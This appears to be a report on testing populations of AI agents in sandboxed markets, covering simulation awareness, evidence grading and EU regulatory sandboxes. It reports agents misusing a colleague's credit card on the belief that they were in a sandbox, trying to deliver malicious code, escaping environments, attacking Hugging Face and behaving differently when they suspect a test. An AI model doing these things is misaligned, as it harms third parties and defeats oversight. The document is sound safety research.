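During one training exercise, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then used it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was right, and nobody lost any money. But Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards concluding they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. That guess is nearly always correct in training, but acting on it is dangerous when a sandbox has a faulty boundary.

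Models also make this mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where they were doing actual work.

An operator who tells the agents in a sealed market that nothing is real therefore takes a risk. The agents may cheat more than they would in a real market and spoil the measurements, and if the boundary fails, they have an excuse to treat real suppliers as simulated. Making everything look real avoids giving them that excuse, but agents that believe it may also conclude that people are watching and judging them, and behave better than they would unobserved. It also means deceiving the agents, and any that notice have a reason to distrust whatever else the operator tells them.

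The experiments suggest that stating boundaries as instructions, which Anthropic already asks its contractors to do, partly solves the problem. Opus 4.7 obeyed an explicit note about access, though it had ignored evidence that the company was real. The internal research model always gave up within four steps of losing its target if its instructions allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty. In an office-supplies market, the equivalent would be an instruction to buy only from the 20 approved suppliers and to report failure if none of them has toner.

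However, instructions become less effective after a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. An operator could have the gateway repeat the rules in every reply to an agent, which would make the replies somewhat longer. The gateway still has to enforce the rules itself, because even a fresh reminder failed one time in ten.

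### Making the setting more realistic

A careful designer can remove many of the clues that give a simulation away. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a crew in a simulated habitat and soon worked out that it was artificial. The equipment readings started at zero, the clock counted from the start of the run, two readings had the same timestamp, and some sensors had placeholder names. The researchers ran the habitat for 24 hours before the agents arrived, renamed the sensors and made other repairs. The agents then stopped calling it a simulation in their reports, though the researchers note that this does not guarantee the agents believed it was real.

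A simulated market offers similar clues. If every supplier answers within a second, has no trading history and has a name like "Supplier 7", an agent has good reason to suspect a simulation. Adding realistic detail can't remove every clue. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that some tasks are suspicious in themselves because nobody yet gives them to real agents. An agent with sole control of a hospital group's purchasing might reasonably wonder whether the hospitals are real, however convincing the invoices are.

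Better models also find more flaws in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects that its conduct is being tested.

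### Starting from records of real work

Another approach starts from real interactions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 public records of people working with coding agents and cut each one partway through. An auditor model then played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges and set up a temptation. In one scenario, the agent could not upload its work with its own credentials but could access a colleague's. Each of three models faced three such scenarios per record, for a total of 900 tests.

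A judge model compared some of the tests with other real records and picked whichever seemed more realistic. The continued records won 42% of these comparisons and the original real records won 43%, a difference too small to matter. Scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch won 29%. Across all 900 tests, five agents wondered whether they were in a test, and none said outright that they were. By comparison, the 100 original records contained one flagged remark.

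This is the best evidence among these studies that a test can look like ordinary work, although an agent may notice differences that a judge misses. The short format is a bigger limitation, because Anthropic's incidents developed over 10 hours or more, and three exchanges give an agent little time to talk itself into anything. A market designer would also need records of real agents trading with one another, which are much harder to find than records of programming. The trades from Project Deal could be a start, but they come from a friendly market among colleagues.

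### Training agents to stop

Developers can also try to make behaviour depend less on what the agent believes. Anthropic trains models on tasks it has deliberately made impossible and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This removes the reward for finding an excuse to continue, though it does not directly teach a model to treat consequences as real.

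Anthropic left early versions of these exercises out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with more of these exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

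The result is promising, but it comes from 12 simulated scenarios that Anthropic designed, so a model could score well by recognising tests of this kind. A stronger check would test whether the improvement persists in situations that models seldom identify as tests, such as when they continue records of real work.

### From one agent to a population

Anthropic, AISI, and Lim and Neo all tested one agent at a time, but some of their findings should carry over to populations almost automatically. If a model is more reckless when it thinks nothing is real, every agent in a market of 1,000 copies has that tendency. Shared instructions that misdescribe the sandbox boundary would also mislead all of them at once.

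A convincing simulation is also harder to maintain with more agents. In Lim and Neo's tests, about one agent in 180 voiced a suspicion. At that rate, five or six agents in a population of 1,000 would be expected to voice one, and if they did so independently, the chance that none would is about 0.4%. In a market with open messaging, any of them could tell the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries within hours, so a rumour that the money is fake could presumably spread as fast. The single-agent experiments cannot show whether other agents would believe the rumour, or whether they would then trade more recklessly.

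Agents with different roles may also differ in how much they suspect they are being tested. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* gave a model several characters to play, and the one written as wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested. Suspicion also grew as the session went on. The researchers asked each question only once per character and call the result illustrative, but the same pattern could develop in a market that runs for weeks with hard-nosed buyers and trusting sellers.

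Anthropic came closest to a group setting with a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. A single agent could find a message board on which other agents had apparently left instructions for the break-in. None of the eight released models in the test attacked, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked in 38% of runs. Unlike in the real incident, the messages were a fixed part of the environment, and no other agents could reply.

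It is also unclear how long a reminder of the rules would remain effective in a group. Mythos 5's own activity alone weakened one within three steps, and in a market, dozens of messages from other agents might arrive in that time. Anthropic says it is extending its tests to multi-agent settings. A market operator could run a simple test by making several copies of a sealed market, adding to half of them an agent that announces everything is simulated, and comparing how often the other agents break the rules.

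## From sandbox results to decisions about opening the boundary

Suppose the agents in the sealed office-supplies market have traded for a month without overspending or fixing prices, and the operator must decide whether to let them buy toner for real firms. Their good behaviour is some reason to do so, but how strong a reason depends on what the market left out and whether the agents thought it was real.

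### From a result inside to a claim about the outside

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh and colleagues, at Fujitsu Research of Europe, treat a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts.

| Part | In the sealed office-supplies market |
|---|---|
| System under test | The 1,000 agents and their model |
| Environment | Simulated customers and last year's price list |
| Boundary | Machines with no outside connection |
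| Controllable inputs | Prices, instructions, a supplier that fails on a chosen day |
| Monitors | Programs that record messages, orders and payments |
| Interventions | A switch that halts trading |
| Preserved evidence | Saved logs, with the versions of the model and software |
| Residual risk | Untested events, and ways out that nobody has found |

A gap in one part can make good work in another much less useful. For example, a complete list of trades is little help in predicting how the agents will behave next month if nobody recorded which version of the model made the trades.

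Singh and colleagues separate sandbox results, such as "In 50 runs against these sellers, no agent exceeded its budget", from claims about deployment, such as "These agents will keep to their budgets when they buy for real firms". Inferring the second from the first requires six kinds of assumption: the simulation is faithful in the respects that matter (fidelity), the runs included the important events (coverage), the monitors recorded what was needed to explain those events (observability), something limits the harm (containment), there is a reason to expect the same results elsewhere (transfer), and somebody is responsible for reviewing the records (governance). Writing these assumptions down makes a failure easier to interpret. For example, if a supplier receives an order that is missing from the log, the observability assumption was false, however realistic the prices were.

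### The weakest-link rule

The framework has 15 dimensions for grading the evidence. Several, such as motor realism and clock accuracy, suit robots and factories better than markets. Four matter most here. Fidelity covers the behaviour of everyone the agents deal with, as well as prices and products. Containment is how well the set-up limits harm, and observability is whether the records are enough to explain a failure. Transfer evidence consists of actual comparisons between results inside and outside the sandbox.

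The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, and evidence that is too unclear to grade counts as Absent when someone relies on it for a claim. Strong requires measurements and records that a reviewer can check. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because they would suggest more precision than the evidence usually has. They then limit the whole claim to its weakest necessary support:

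cap on the claim = lowest grade among the necessary dimensions.

A dimension is necessary if its failure alone would invalidate the argument. In Singh and colleagues' closest example to a market, agents are tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, which use self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Complete records of these tests can justify Strong grades for observability and repeatability. But nobody has tested whether the permission checks would restrain the agents on real accounts. Containment evidence for the claim that the agents can safely use real accounts is therefore Absent, and because containment is necessary to that claim, the claim as a whole is Absent too. The tests can still support the narrower claim that the agents can complete the tasks with the tools provided.

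### Grading the three office-supplies markets

The illustrative grades below are for the claim that the agents can buy supplies for real firms, with nobody checking each order, and cause no serious loss to the firms or anyone else. They assume that the operator has tested the air gap and the gateway.

| | Sealed | Gated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Weak: simulated customers, old prices | Moderate: real prices, 20 real suppliers | Strong: the real market |
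| Containment during the test | Strong: air gap | Moderate: gateway, but suppliers' own connections are only partly known | Weak: each firm can stop only its own agents |
| Observability | Strong: complete logs | Moderate: complete only up to the gateway | Weak: nobody has all the firms' logs |
| Transfer | Absent: no comparison with real trading | Weak: comparisons for small orders only | Moderate: real results, incompletely recorded |
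| Cap on the claim | Absent | Weak | Weak |

Averaging the grades would hide that each market has a different problem. If Absent counts as 0, Weak as 1, Moderate as 2 and Strong as 3, all three markets average 1.75, just below Moderate. Yet the gated market needs more comparisons with real trading, while the open one needs shared records and a way to stop everybody's agents.

Averaging also lets strong containment offset weak realism, even though containment only limits the harm a test can do and the result has no predictive value without realism. If the simulated suppliers never raise their prices, the operator can safely run a million more orders behind the air gap and still not learn what happens when 500 buyers order toner on the same morning. The air gap will also be gone once the agents buy for real firms. A month of testing behind it does not show whether a spending limit would hold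 on a real account, so if the claim relies on that limit, its containment grade is Absent, as in the WebArena example.

Under the rule, the records behind the lowest grades need the most protection, because faked evidence can raise the cap only if it raises every grade that is currently the lowest. In the gated market, an agent that tampered with the trading logs would gain nothing unless the comparisons with real orders also improved.

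### Whether the rule is too strict

Transfer evidence comes from trading with the outside, so a market that has never opened will always have a grade of Absent. The rule limits what an operator may conclude about deployment, but the operator can still open the market a little on the basis of a narrower claim, such as that the population cannot spend more than $5,000 a day. If the gateway enforces that limit, the claim holds however the agents behave, so it does not depend on how realistic the simulated customers are.

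Singh and colleagues allow for this kind of protection if the protective mechanism has its own supporting evidence and does not depend on whatever it guards against. If the gateway reads the day's spending from a ledger that the agents can edit, the protection again depends on their honesty. The $5,000 limit also does not cover leaked passwords or copied prices, for which the operator needs other claims and evidence.

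The rule could be too harsh when separate pieces of evidence support the same point. Suppose a simulation and a small field trial, both weak, independently find that agents lose track of deliveries. Together they are more convincing than either alone, and the claim could rest on either one, so it would be sensible to grade them jointly. The minimum would then apply only across evidence that the claim needs.

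The rule is also too lenient in one respect. If a claim depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all four hold is only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, yet the cap is the same as for a single assumption. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is not a probability of safety and that Strong grades throughout do not prove a claim.

The larger weakness is that people choose the grades and the list of necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but they leave the list to judgement where no standard settles it. They assigned the grades in their own examples and report no new experiments, so it remains unknown whether sandboxes with higher caps lead to fewer failures after release. The rule is most useful for finding what to measure next. It does not establish what grade is good enough,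 which should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Opening the market in stages

Singh and colleagues describe testing as a series of stages, each of which removes one simplifying assumption. Before starting the next stage, the developers should state which assumption it will test and what they have added to limit the damage if that assumption is false. The five stages below apply this to the office-supplies market, with illustrative criteria.

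| Stage | Evidence required to move on | Signal to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Results hold when different models play the sellers; supervised escape attempts fail | A result reverses in reruns; an agent reaches anything outside |
| Live inputs, no outputs | The agents' cost forecasts match real quotes that staff obtain separately | Text in the incoming data redirects an agent; any request gets out |
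| Proposed actions that people carry out | Very few serious errors in the original proposals; reviewers catch planted errors | Reviewers miss planted errors; agents split orders or put pressure on reviewers |
| Capped real transactions | Limits and the halt hold under deliberate overload; losses stay within the forecast | Trading suddenly speeds up; a supplier reports an order missing from the log |
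| Wider access | To stay at this stage: shared incident records and a halt that covers every firm | People outside the market lose money or supplies |

With live inputs, the agents see current prices and error messages, but suppliers do not react until employees place the orders that the agents propose. The employees also make the results harder to interpret because, as Singh and colleagues warn, human operators can mask a system's failures. If an employee corrects "500 chairs" to "5 chairs" before sending the order, the supplier's records will not show the agent's mistake. The operator should therefore save each original proposal and count the errors in those.

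A larger population requires more evidence. Finding no serious error in 300 proposals is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or 200 serious errors an hour in a market where agents take 20,000 actions an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 proposals without a serious error and, at two minutes each, 1,000 hours of review. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a false report of a toner shortage might mislead all 500 buyers at once. The 30,000 proposals may not include such an event, so the operator should also stage one.

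In the capped stage the agents spend money themselves, as the shop agent did indirectly in Project Vend, where the small scale kept losses low. Raising the cap by doubling it is safer than removing it after a good month. The extra cost of bulk buying grows with the square of the volume, so doubling the orders quadruples it, while a jump from $5,000 to $500,000 a day would multiply it by 10,000. Seven doublings take the cap from $5,000 to past $500,000, and the operator can stop after any of them.

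The operator needs a plan for restarting the agents as well as for stopping them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues ask for safe ways to resume activity when an interruption proves unnecessary. An agent halted in the middle of an order may not know whether the order went through, and might place it again.

How far the operator should step back depends on which assumption failed. If an order is missing from the log, the operator has reason to return to the last stage at which the log was complete. If a spending limit fails under overload, it makes sense to go back to proposals until engineers have repaired the gateway. A new model is a reason to repeat the earlier stages, since the transfer evidence came from the old one. But if the stages take a year and the developer replaces the model every four months, the operator will never finish them with a current model, and will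 have to either keep using an old model or rely on evidence collected from one.

Stepping back also gets harder over time. Closing a channel does not undo a password leak, and by the time access is wide, suppliers may have dismissed the staff who used to take orders by telephone. The operator should therefore agree with suppliers and customers on the signals for stepping back before each opening, when nobody yet has much to lose by it.

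### Who should decide

Tomašev and colleagues expect permeability to differ by sector, with sealed tests coming first mainly in higher-risk sectors, and they want developers to begin with narrow uses. Both suggestions are sensible, since a mistaken order for paper does less harm than a mistaken order for medicine. But the sector mainly indicates how harmful the permitted actions are. An agent that escapes through a flaw in the gateway can do just as much damage if its job was to order paper as if it was to order medicine. An operator in a low-risk sector could therefore skip some of the tests of realism, but not the tests of the boundary.

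Neither *Virtual Agent Economies* nor *Distributional AGI Safety* assigns the decision to open the boundary to a particular body. A developer knows its own system best and can act fastest, but it also gains from opening early, while suppliers and their customers bear part of the risk. Tomašev and colleagues recommend layers of protection that include certified human overseers with authority to intervene. Singh and colleagues want an independent reviewer to be able to replay an experiment from its records, and they suggest rerunning some kinds of test in a second laboratory. METR also wants independent investigations of serious incidents.

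The incidents of 2026 support the case for outside verification. OpenAI had described the environment its agents escaped from as highly isolated, and Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents within six weeks. An outsider could have helped even if both companies were honest.

Verification has limits too. Replaying an experiment can show that the records are genuine, but Singh and colleagues note that an honest but biased interpretation can survive such checks. A reviewer who receives 50 good runs also has to ask whether other runs went unreported. Publishing the test scenarios lets developers train agents to pass them, while keeping them private prevents other researchers from reproducing the results. Singh and colleagues suggest rotating or withholding some scenarios, but accept that the tension remains.

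It would be reasonable for outsiders to check the boundary from the first stage, because a hidden connection can hurt people even when the developer thinks the sandbox is sealed. Checks on realism can wait until the agents' proposals start to affect real suppliers, because before then a poor forecast mostly wastes the developer's own time.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market. These powers give developers a reason to test carefully, but the AI Office's 38 new staff cannot examine every sandbox.

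### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised legal arrangement for testing a product, and it need not isolate anything. The European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the definition in the EU's AI Act, under which an authority lets a company develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time, "where appropriate in real-world conditions". An office-supplies market could be in a regulatory sandbox even with full internet access, and sealing it would not necessarily bring it under a regulator. The UK and Norway already have regulatory sandboxes for AI.

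In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the deadline for every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other states, to 2 August 2027. The AI Office may also set one up for the systems it supervises, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those that belong to very large online platforms. A developer that ran a market on its own model could apply to the AI Office, while a start-up that used somebody else's model would normally go to a national authority.

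The amended European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out the main duties:

- The company and the authority agree on a plan, which includes any testing in real-world conditions.
- The authority supervises the work and can suspend it, temporarily or permanently, if nothing can effectively reduce a significant risk.
- The company remains liable for damage to third parties. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act.
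- The authority writes an exit report on the activities and results, and publishes at least a summary of its own annual report.

A supplier left with 500 unwanted chairs could still claim compensation where liability law allows it, but only after the loss. The exit report may be more useful to other operators than the annual summary, but it becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

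The Greek business site newmoney reports that Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 later set more detailed rules for these sandboxes, which are common and binding. The sandboxes admit only systems that are not yet on the market or have changed substantially, and small firms and start-ups can take part free of charge. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that EU governments have also agreed on a recommendation for regulatory sandboxes in general, which calls for an exit strategy and for procedures to end experiments that could cause harm. These procedures resemble the signals to step back in a staged opening, although the recommendation leaves the details to member states.

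Spain has completed a regulatory sandbox for AI. Nuevo Crónica's *IA* reports 44 applications and a budget of about €4.3 million. Participants received training on their legal obligations, then adapted their systems and had them checked against the AI Act. This process differs from testing how 1,000 agents behave during a toner shortage.

Completing a regulatory sandbox does not certify a product. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* describes draft detailed rules under which the exit documents were evidence of participation and learning, not a declaration that a system complied with the Act. This is consistent with Article 57, which lets companies use the documents to support a later assessment and requires assessors to take them positively into account. Singh and colleagues likewise classify regulatory sandboxes as evidence about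 process, and warn against mistaking participation for technical validation. The gated office-supplies market could earn a better grade for its governance records by taking part, but its cap would remain Weak until somebody compared its results with real trading on a larger scale.
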